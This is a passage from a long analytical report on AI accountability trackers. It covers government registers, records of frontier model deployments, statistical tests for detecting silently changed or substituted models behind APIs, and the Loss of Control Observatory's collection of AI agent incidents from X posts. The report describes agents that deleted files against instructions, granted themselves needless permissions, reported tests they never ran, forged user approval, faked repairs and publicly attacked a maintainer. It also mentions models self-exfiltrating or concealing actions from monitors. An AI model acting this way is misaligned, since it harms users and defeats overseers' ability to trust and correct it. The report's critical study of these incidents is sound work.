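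A citation in an official report would be stronger evidence that a database is used, but not that it changed policy, because officials often cite databases to illustrate a problem they have already decided to address. No legislature or regulator appears to have attributed a decision to a particular database record. Mengesha and colleagues describe policy influence as a hope, suggesting that better analysis might persuade governments to introduce systematic reporting.

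### Disclosure without power

Sceptics argue that publishing a list changes little unless somebody can act on it. In Australia, for example, agencies must publish transparency statements, but the ADM+S Centre, a research centre there, calls the requirement "toothless in practice" because agencies face no penalty for ignoring it. The centre also complained that there was no central register of the statements. Ben Swift's archive now fills much of that gap, but Swift can't penalise agencies that publish nothing.

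Disclosure may protect a harmful system by making it look properly supervised. Das and colleagues warn that registers can offer "visibility without contestability", where people can see a system but cannot challenge it. They found that 86 per cent of the systems on Canada's official register were for internal use, and the entries described them more as reliable tools than as decisions someone might dispute.

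The British government's 2023 answer lends this argument some support. Ministers declined to create a legal duty, citing the voluntary standard and their efforts to promote it. In early 2025, while departments were adding records quickly, the government was also taking a data bill through Parliament that would allow more decisions without human involvement. The people affected could lose legal protection even if departments published every record the standard required.

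The longer official list has not satisfied campaigners. When it had more than 130 records, Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) still described the public sector's adoption of AI as opaque and unaccountable. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records a parliamentary question from January 2026 about how the government enforced compliance with the standard, nearly two years after ministers made it mandatory.

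One reply to the sceptics is that watchdogs don't need formal powers if they can reach people who have them. De Troya and colleagues point out that civil society groups have no authority over a Dutch city but can influence policymakers and municipal ombudsmen. City councils appoint the ombudsmen, and municipalities must cooperate with their investigations. An ombudsman who receives ten similar complaints could use a tracker to check whether they involve the same software.

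Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in an official register in the Netherlands can also make public bodies think harder about their own systems. A watchdog's list might have some of this effect if officials check it before journalists do, but nobody has shown that officials do this.

Official registers risk legitimising a system more than watchdogs' lists do, because a department's entry about its own system can look like certification. PLP grades openness and flags missing assessments in its register, so most entries reflect badly on the tools they describe. A good grade could still mislead people, because a department can be open about a tool that works badly. PLP could reduce that risk by stating beside each grade that it measures disclosure, not accuracy or fairness.

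The evidence so far supports the sceptics' view that disclosure rarely changes a decision by itself, but trackers can still help. Britain's departments largely ignored both PLP's register and a formal mandate until ministers, peers and journalists together put pressure on them, using some evidence from the register.

### The missing counterfactual

No study appears to offer a credible counterfactual for any of these trackers. The Government Digital Service reports that it evaluated the effect of official records on public trust in March 2026, but whether an outside list changes what departments do is a different question. The other evidence is sequences of events, citations and the recollections of people with an interest in the answer.

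A better study of Britain would be feasible, because PLP's register and the official records are both dated. A researcher could take central government tools already in use in February 2023 and compare how soon departments published records for those PLP had listed and for similar ones it had missed. If the listed tools got records sooner, that would suggest PLP had some influence.

The comparison would have two weaknesses. PLP concentrated on contentious systems, which departments may be slowest to disclose, so the comparison could fail to detect a real influence. The study would also omit tools that neither PLP nor the government has listed. Matching tools by department and purpose would help with the first problem but not the second.

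A watchdog could get a firmer answer by running an experiment. If it had evidence of missing records at 40 public bodies, it could choose 20 at random, write to them about the omissions, and wait six months before writing to the others. If 10 of the first 20 had published the missing records by then and only two of the others had, the letters would be the most likely explanation. If the numbers were six and four, the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment would measure the effect of letters based on a tracker, not the tracker's overall effect, but it would take little more work than sending the letters anyway.

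## Tracking which frontier models are deployed and in what version

Frontier models are hard to track because the same model can power its developer's own chatbot, other companies' products and a government department's software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 prominent AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nearly all relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

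One of the 30 is HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. Breeze supports only OpenAI's models and selects one automatically. A travel agency that answers customers through Breeze may not know which version generates its replies, and OpenAI may not know the agency exists. An inventory with a single entry for "GPT" would not help a customer with a complaint.

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs degraded 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In three incidents the same year, Grok, the chatbot on X, ran with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two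 of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

### What one record should contain

A usable record would cover one version of a model that one organisation runs through one access route, with a stated set of safeguards, between two dates. The access route could be an app, a programming interface (API) or a downloaded copy. Safeguards need their own field because a model without its filters can do things that the public version refuses to do. When the safeguards change, the tracker would close the old record and open a new one, so that a lawyer could look up what was running on a particular day.

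A release can be short-lived, so trackers need to record when a model is suspended as well as when it launches. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. A list of launch dates alone would suggest that the model had been continuously available.

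Gemini 3.1 Pro is a good test case because Google DeepMind answered detailed questions about it in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Google has newer models now, so the entry below describes the situation on 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

| Field | What public documents establish | What outsiders can't tell |
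|---|---|---|
| Model version | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with minor fine-tuning after the safety tests | What the fine-tuning changed |
| Operator and route | Google, through its own app and API | Every other product that uses the model, and how heavily |
| Safeguards | The public version has filters that Google DeepMind removed for some outside testers | When Google adjusts the filters |
| Outside tests | Google DeepMind paid for tests and published summaries | The testers' full findings |
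| Dates | Available by 3 June 2026 | When Google's staff began using it, and any unannounced changes |

Google DeepMind gave an inconsistent answer about whether it had released the version it tested. It chose the answer that it had modified the model after the final safety tests and documented all the changes, but commented that the changes were very minor and that the model card summary for 3.1 Pro had not mentioned them. The company pointed to fuller reports on other models, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considers its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. The changes may well have been trivial, but a reader of the summary would have assumed that Google tested exactly what it released. Three companies told the institute that they had released the same version they tested.

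### Public sources for the record

System cards and model cards, which developers publish alongside a model, contain the most information about tests and safeguards. They describe the model at launch, and the developer decides what to include. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over how their documents present outside testers' findings. The cards also tend to describe a model on its own, although its tools and permissions affect what it can do. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of the 30 agents they examined.

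Release notes are a better source for dates. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that all 13 companies it assessed published a change log. But at least six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not explain how they number and retire versions, so outsiders can't be sure that every change gets a new number.

An API's model list gives the names that customers can request. Some names are "pinned" to a version, which signals that the model behind them will stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that regulators may assess a model once and then assume that the API will keep serving it. That assumption can be wrong even when the provider discloses a change. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company announced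 the switch in its change log, but a tracker that saved only the list of accepted names could have missed it.

Anyone can download a model's internal numbers (its weights) from an open-weight repository. Trackers can therefore identify a version by computing a digital fingerprint of its files and checking later copies against it. But trackers can't tell from the repository who is running the model, and private copies may leave no public trace.

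Cloud catalogues identify some of the operators. OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, lists many companies that serve the same open-weight models. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, collected answers from 21 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) serving Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Four differed from ordinary service in a documented or measurable way, because the provider had heavily compressed the weights, added its own system prompt or ignored customers' settings. A tracker would need a separate record for each endpoint, and the compression field would be blank in some records because the provider did not state it.

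Website owners' logs could add evidence that a product is in active use. ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends with a cryptographic key, so a website can confirm where the visit came from. Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues covered, it was the only one to do so, and six others presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

Procurement records are a weak guide to versions, because a three-year contract for an AI assistant will probably outlast several versions of the model inside it. Developers don't always know how customers use their models, either. The Future of Life Institute reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in an American strike during the campaign against Iran, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system.

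### Existing indexes of frontier developers

Three regularly revised indexes already collect some of this information. They assess companies or products rather than individual deployments.

| Index | Latest edition | Main results | How its makers check developers' statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | December 2025 | 13 companies average 41 out of 100; IBM has 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 | Two researchers score each item separately, then the company can respond |
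| AI Agent Index | February 2026 | No public information for 135 of 240 safety fields across 30 agents | A second researcher reviews each entry, then the developer has four weeks to correct it |
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; Meta D+; Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud D-; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F | Seven experts grade public evidence and survey answers |

These checks catch misreadings and omissions by the researchers, but not false statements by the developers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Staufer and colleagues opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could, but ran no experiments on how the agents behaved. They wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that a feature was absent, a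 distinction that any deployment tracker should copy.

The companies' responses also affect the results. In the transparency index, scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after companies saw their draft results and clarified or added disclosures. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 in 2024, so Wan and colleagues compiled the other six from public documents. A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive or that its staff had no time to respond. Staufer and colleagues received substantive comments from the developers of only four of the 30 agents.

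The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the drop exaggerates any change in companies' behaviour because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. The deployment results are more useful than the trend. Nine companies disclosed their main distribution channels, but none gave detailed usage statistics for its flagship model. Companies earned only 25 per cent of the available points for usage data.

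An annual index is also too slow to track model versions. Wan and colleagues assessed the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and published the results that December. Automation could shorten the delay. An AI agent that searched the same public sources found relevant information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but missed information they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so people still had to check its work.

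The AI Safety Index covers the companies' safety commitments, which have grown in number but weakened in some respects. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Trackers need to keep the text of every version of each framework, because recording only whether each company had one would have shown steady progress.

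The index's grades partly measure agreement with the institute's priorities. The 37 indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The reviewers also choose their own weights for the indicators. For information about a single commitment, the underlying evidence, which the institute publishes, is more useful than the overall grade.

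Some smaller trackers have trouble keeping up. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates published safety frameworks, had updated its ratings as of July 2026. But two projects by Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, had not changed since September 2025. When the Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, it had to add more recent work itself.

### Testing whether a model has changed

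Outsiders can check some of what providers state by comparing a model's answers over time. One changed answer proves nothing, because models choose their words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, dealt with this by comparing two whole sets of answers:

1. Choose about 25 prompts.
2. Collect roughly ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and ten from the API, using the same settings.
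3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word).
4. Calculate the difference between the sets: average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the API set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate. If the real difference is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, conclude that the API is serving something different.

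Suppose that, on average, two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions and two answers from the API also match at 12, but an answer from the copy matches an answer from the API at only nine. The difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It would be close to zero if the models were identical.

This test wrongly flags an unchanged model 5 per cent of the time. In simulations, it detected a typical alteration, such as compression or a hidden watermark, 77 per cent of the time, but it detected the mildest compression much less often. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each. False alarms alone would have produced one or two flags. A tracker that ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year from each unchanged endpoint (365 × 0.05), so it would need a stricter threshold or a second test to confirm each alarm.

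Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Gemini, so they can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. This can show that something changed between two dates, but not what changed or whether the first version was the one the developer had tested.

Chauvin and colleagues have since made continuous monitoring much cheaper. They look for prompts for which two first words of the model's response are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can alter which one is more likely. To find them, they send many very short inputs three times each at the lowest randomness setting and keep those that produce different first words. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, then only three times each at every later check.

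An unchanged model that is evenly split between two words will still give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). But this would happen on all five prompts at once in only about one in 1,000 checks. Chauvin and colleagues also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. On deliberately altered open models, their method ranked an altered model above an unaltered one 90 per cent of the time. Checking hourly at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $2.20 a year.

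They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's change log confirmed one of these, the Mistral switch, but the causes of the others are less certain. The study left out expensive endpoints, so it doesn't show how well the method works on the most expensive flagship models. The method failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first word. Developers often hide the reasoning of their flagship models too, so this may be a bigger obstacle than price.

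A provider can also cheat on only some requests, for example by sending one in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* aims to detect this without accusing honest providers, which often run the same model with different settings. An auditor uses the public weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. The auditor then finds the randomness setting that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for most of the honest differences, and counts the answers that are still over three standard deviations more surprising than expected. The test flags the provider if there are more of these answers than the advertised model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

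*API-TAIL* tested its method at 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, and the highest false alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. When one in ten of 200 requests went to a substitute, the method raised the alarm at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never did in the cases where the researchers tried both. But when its requests imitated ordinary use, *API-TAIL*'s method almost never detected Alibaba's own deployment of the previous Qwen release, even when that model wrote a quarter of the answers. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't audit GPT, Claude or Gemini.

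Whether a test detects a substituted model also depends on the prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates that about 72 requests would reveal a provider that sent a tenth of its traffic to a heavily compressed copy of a very small Qwen model, if the prompts allowed many different answers. Prompts with predictable answers did not reveal it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the official model's. It also warns that passing the test doesn't prove a provider serves the model it advertises, since the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

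### Models that only the developer uses

None of these tests works on a model that outsiders can't query. Internal deployment is the largest gap in any public record of frontier models. A developer's staff may use a new model for research, coding or security work well before customers can, and customers may never get access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that internal versions may have different configurations and privileged access to the company's systems, and that using them doesn't produce the public signals that a release does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that far less is known about how companies decide whether to use a model internally than about how they decide whether to release one.

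The existing indexes barely cover this use. Staufer and colleagues excluded company-internal products. Seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index described the stages of a release, but such descriptions can be very general. Google explains, without giving dates, that deployment may start with internal testing, then extend to trusted outsiders and then to a small share of users.

The Future of Life Institute's survey has some of the most specific public information. OpenAI answered that outside testers finished their safety tests after the model was already in broad use inside the company. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess internal risks before such use. Another company answered that its outside tests came before broad internal use. OpenAI acknowledged that a highly capable model inclined to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research could plausibly succeed.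 It also described an automated monitor that reads the full record of its internal coding agents' work, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. The survey does not show how often the monitor raises an alert or what it misses.

Outsiders could also learn of internal use by accident. If two computer scientists published a proof and credited it to a developer's unreleased model, the credit would be evidence of a deployment that no product list contains.

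*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of information: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A credit like the one in this hypothetical paper would provide some of the information on capabilities and usage.

| Category | What the credit would establish | What a tracker would still need |
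|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The model can produce a new proof | Results of tests for dangerous abilities |
| Usage | Someone had used it for mathematical research by the paper's date | How many staff use it, for what, and since when |
| Safety mitigations | Nothing | Its filters, monitoring and access to company systems |
| Governance | Nothing | Who approved internal use, and on what evidence |

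Charnock and colleagues intend their framework for system cards and for the private reports that some new laws require. They also weigh the risks of disclosing each category of information. For example, a detailed account of a model's access to internal systems could help an attacker, while the date when broad internal use began seems much less sensitive.

Until developers publish such dates, a tracker can log cases where papers, talks or staff posts accidentally reveal an unreleased model in use, and mark the version as unknown. If a later system card identified the model, the tracker could calculate the minimum time it had been in use before release.

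## Finding frontier-model incidents in what users post

The Loss of Control Observatory searches X for screenshots that some users post of what AI models do once people give them access to files, email and servers. Users are often the first to find out about this behavior, which a list of model versions doesn't show.

Its founders objected that news-based databases were slow as well as biased towards dramatic stories. An incident can take months to appear in one, and even the EU's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident. A government deciding whether to have a model shut down might need to know within hours. Some incidents had already come to light first on X, including one involving a coding agent made by Replit, which updated the product after the publicity. Outsiders can also search X without legal powers or a developer's cooperation.

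Shaffer Shane and colleagues look for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A goal is misaligned if it differs from what the user or developer intended, and the pursuit is covert if the system conceals what it is doing. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which is misaligned or covert but not necessarily both, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

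They collect only posts with an image or a public link to a chatbot conversation. Links are more reliable and usually show more of the conversation, but screenshots can show what a coding agent did on somebody's computer, and the user often adds an explanation.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The published study covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Step | What happens | What remains |
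|---|---|---|
| Search | Software collects posts that match a list of keywords and include an image or chat link | 3,391,950 posts |
| First filter | A cheap language model discards posts that seem irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 rates the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts with at least 5 stay in | 895 posts |
| Deduplication | The researchers group posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

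To match, a post had to mention AI and contain either a word suggesting misbehaviour, such as "sabotage", or a reaction, such as "yikes" or a skull emoji. Most matches had nothing to do with scheming. The first model had instructions to keep borderline posts, but it still removed 94.6 per cent of matches.

A post must score at least 5 on the scoring scale to count. It gets 4 if the behaviour is unusual but an innocent explanation remains plausible, and 5 if a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than the innocent one. Claude's instructions are to choose the lower score when unsure, to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and to exclude or mark down jokes, advertising and behaviour that the user deliberately provoked.

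Of the 698 incidents, 516 (about three-quarters) scored 5, the minimum needed to qualify. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Raising the threshold by one point would have cut the total to 182, and raising it by two would have cut it to 30.

Deduplication had three stages. Software first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, such as Claude deleting data, if their wording was at least slightly similar. That left 690. Finally, the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts and made corrections that brought the total to 698. (The paper's software list gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this "manual review", so the model that scored the posts seems to have helped check the groups too.)

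Merging duplicate posts matters because a few stories attract so much attention. One agent's mass deletion of a user's emails accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, and merging those removed 111 of the 197 duplicates.

The final review also introduced an error. The software had grouped five posts about Replit, and the reviewers split them into five incidents. According to the paper's descriptions, two of the posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same erased codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several companies' agents. That makes two separate Replit incidents. The database deletion also appears to be one that *Fortune* covered in July 2025, before the study period began, so the Observatory seems to count incidents by the date of the post. Three extra incidents hardly affect a total of 698, but nobody reviewed the groups of two posts, where the software may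 have merged separate events.

### What the agents did

The incident that scored 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used programming library for drawing charts. An AI agent submitted a change to the code, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which didn't explicitly call for anything like this.

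Most of the other incidents were smaller. Agents deleted files after their users had told them to stop, gave themselves permissions they didn't need, or reported tests they had never run. One agent spent seven hours posing as another company's model. Over several months, Grok told a user about review queues and support tickets that did not exist.

The harm was usually limited and often reversible, because most of the agents were working on code and data with backups. But one coding agent erased a drive containing years of photographs and client work, and another caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. A third agent, which controlled a cryptocurrency fund, sent about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for much less.

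Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the most serious cases may not involve scheming. One agent that erased a drive had apparently misunderstood a request to clear a cache, and a stranger had manipulated a cryptocurrency agent. These cases are good reasons to limit what agents can do without approval, but they don't show that the agents had hidden goals.

Several other examples depend on what a model wrote after its user confronted it. One wrote that it had faked a repair "so you'd stop being angry", and another that it had invented trading results "to sound authoritative". Chatbots often agree with a user who accuses them, and they can generate a plausible motive for almost anything. If the screenshot is genuine, the fake repair is decent evidence of misbehaviour, but the model's explanation is poor evidence of why it happened. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly caution that the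 reasoning models display may not reflect how they reached an answer.

Most of the Observatory's records also describe something less serious than its name suggests. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety lab Apollo Research, grades loss of control by how many people an event affects, how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Its lowest degree is "deviation", followed by bounded and strict loss of control. Most of the Observatory's incidents would probably be deviations at most, since each affected one user who could still switch the agent off.

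The incidents are most useful as evidence that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. Experimenters had already seen models deceive other models to complete a task, but critics could call the experiments contrived. The posts include apparent cases of such deception in ordinary work. Researchers could also use the posts to design new experiments. For example, some models mistook a real conversation for a test, and researchers could check whether that belief makes a model behave worse.

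### What the validation shows

To test the scoring, two expert reviewers and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This takes the gap between two scores for each post and squares it, so a 5 against a 6 counts as 1, while a 2 against a 6 counts as 16. It then compares the average with the one that would result from shuffling each rater's scores among the posts at random:

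kappa = 1 − (average squared gap / average squared gap expected by chance)

Identical scores give a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The two reviewers reached 0.70, meaning their squared disagreements were 30 per cent of what chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the reviewers' consensus, which was usually the average of their two scores. It also gave almost the same scores when the researchers repeated the test.

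Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that Claude agreed with the two reviewers' average scores more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other. But this comparison favours Claude, because averaging cancels out some of the reviewers' individual errors. If those errors were independent and similar in size, a third reviewer of the same quality would be expected to reach about 0.76 against the average. Claude therefore scored the posts about as well as another expert would have. It was also the best of the nine models on these posts, and some of its lead may be luck.

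The test doesn't show how many of the 895 posts are false positives. The researchers chose the 52 test posts to include examples of each behaviour alongside posts without evidence of any, whereas in actual use only about one post in 205 passes the scoring. When real cases are this rare, an error rate too low to notice in a small, balanced sample can account for much of the results. If Claude wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 400, about 460 of the 895 posts, more than half, would be false positives.

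The number of missed cases is even less certain, because the test covered only the scoring. The first filter discarded about 3.2 million posts, and the paper reports no check of them. If one in 1,000 of those posts showed a real incident, the filter missed about 3,200, more than four times as many as the Observatory counted.

Two random samples would answer most of these questions. For the first, experts could read 200 of the 895 posts in full, contact the people who wrote them and estimate the share of genuine cases to within about seven percentage points. Contacting users matters because kappa only measures agreement, and the two reviewers and Claude could all give a convincing fake screenshot the same high score. For the second, experts could read a few thousand of the discarded posts.

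Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators can't verify every card either, but a cluster of similar reports can prompt an investigation. The comparison is fair for spotting new problems but works less well for trends, because a medicines regulator can find out how many people were prescribed a drug, and the Observatory has no such figure for agents.

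### The fivefold increase

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, 4.9 times as many. Posts that passed the first filter grew only by a factor of 1.7, from about 31,000 to 53,000, and negative posts about AI in general grew by a factor of 1.3. If people had simply been complaining more, the three figures should have grown at similar rates.

The increase is also far too large to be due to chance. In a regression on the daily counts, growth was about 47 per cent a month. When the researchers controlled for the two kinds of related post, the daily coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, which is equivalent to growth of roughly 27 per cent a month. So general discussion explains some, but not most, of the increase.

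The remaining growth could still have causes other than a change in how models behave. Many of the related posts are about chatbots, while the incidents mostly involve agents, which started from a smaller base. If three times as many people were using agents by March, and each user who saw an incident was 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence of it, the count would be 4.8 times as high (3 × 1.6) without any agent behaving worse.

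| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use of agents | Rapid growth in agent tools | Incidents per million agent sessions |
| New products | At least nine releases of agent models or software during the study | Monthly rates for one unchanged product |
| More attention | One story produced 112 posts | A survey asking users what they saw and whether they posted it |
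| Worse behaviour | Incidents grew faster than related posts | Old and new models given the same tasks |

Wider use is probably the largest factor. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. The new products in the study period included OpenClaw, the free agent software involved in both the matplotlib dispute and the email deletion.

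Attention could also have increased the number of well-documented incidents more than it increased general discussion. A programmer who had seen a stranger's lost emails widely discussed on X might photograph an error that they would previously have just fixed.

Models' behaviour may still have changed. New models can work for longer without supervision, which gives them more chances to depart from their instructions, and developers may have trained them to finish tasks too single-mindedly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list all these possibilities and don't claim to have separated their effects. They accept that they can't use their method to track a model's propensity to scheme without knowing how many interactions went normally.

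Some press reports were less careful. Common Dreams wrote that the systems were disobeying commands "nearly five times as often" as in October, which treats a count of posts as a measure of how often the systems disobey. TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) described the incidents as "AI misuse", although the scoring tries to exclude deliberate misuse by users.

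### The summer of 2026

On 28 August the Centre published new figures, which IT之家 reported. The Observatory had recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, a 94 per cent increase. In several of the new cases, agents had forged their users' approval and then acted on it. The Centre said most of the incidents had not caused major harm.

The near-doubling looks less dramatic beside the earlier data.

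| Period | Incidents per day |
|---|---|
| First month of the study (October–November 2025) | 2.0 |
| Earlier peak (March 2026) | 10.5 |
| June 2026 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 11.3 |

June was a low month, and July's average was still slightly below the March peak. The 30 days to 7 August set a record, but by only 8 per cent. The use of agents very probably grew by more than that between March and August, in which case the number of posted incidents per agent fell. Agents may have behaved better, or users may just have become less likely to post about incidents such as a deleted folder.

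There is some evidence that incidents are becoming more severe. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that the share of incidents with more serious consequences also grew. More posts alone wouldn't cause that, but users giving agents access to more important accounts and files could. The Observatory warned that its statistics depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems.

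Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives the Observatory's running total of more than 1,600 incidents as the figure for 2026. But the Observatory's data start in October 2025, so the total may include incidents from 2025.

### Responses from developers and researchers

The Observatory used the July figures to call on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents (The News International, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high*, 2026). In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026). The timing doesn't show that the Observatory influenced OpenAI, which was already under pressure because its models had compromised another AI company's systems during a security test that summer.

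Replit's earlier update is a clearer case of posts on X changing a product, but it came before the Observatory existed. A tracker could show a developer that 20 users with few followers have had the same problem, which a single viral post can't do.

In 2025, before the Observatory existed, Summerfield and colleagues made some of the strongest criticisms relevant to it. They argued that research on scheming relied too much on anecdotes and too little on testing hypotheses, and they objected to experiments that encouraged models to misbehave. The Observatory largely avoids the second problem because its incidents come from ordinary use, but its 698 incidents are still anecdotes without a comparison group. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend combining posts with experiments, regulators' reports and developers' internal data, which would be a better basis for claims about causes.

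### Comparison with the news-based databases

Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the AI Incident Database contained "only a small fraction" of the incidents in the original study, but they don't give a number. Later figures allow a rough upper limit. Atherton lists 148 records for May to July 2026, covering incidents of every kind, while the Observatory found 464 incidents in June and July alone. Even if all 148 were among the Observatory's cases, the database would have added less than a third of those cases by the end of July. The real share must be much smaller, because many of the 148 concern other matters, such as wrongful arrests.

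The two trackers have different entry rules, so this isn't simply a failure by the database's editors. The database covers only incidents that involve harm or near harm, whereas the Observatory also records cases such as an agent lying about saving a file, even if the user noticed in time. A fair comparison would include only the Observatory's incidents that caused harm. The Centre could publish that subset because the Observatory's scoring model already rates harm separately.

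In the OECD's monitor, the same material became another composite entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which treats the whole July increase as one incident. Its machine-written explanation refers to injuries from cyberattacks, although the Centre had said that most cases caused no major harm.

### Incidents that nobody posts

The Observatory's incidents come from people who noticed a problem, could show it to others and chose to do so on X.

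| Incident | Why the Observatory is likely to miss it |
|---|---|
| An agent conceals what it did, and the concealment works | The user doesn't know |
| An agent damages a company's private systems | Staff have to keep the details confidential |
| A chatbot misleads a patient or a pupil | The user may not recognise the behaviour as unusual |
| A user complains on Reddit or GitHub | The Observatory's study searched only X |
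| A user complains in Japanese | The published search terms are English words, product names and emoji |
| A model misbehaves during its developer's tests | There is no outside user |

Trackers could fairly easily narrow the third, fourth and fifth gaps by adding more platforms, more languages and a form for direct reports. Confidentiality is harder to address, although a company might share an incident with a tracker that promised not to name the company.

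Successful concealment is the most worrying gap, because the Observatory was set up to find covert behaviour. It can record only attempts that somebody discovered. If models became better at hiding their actions, the count could fall while the danger grew. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

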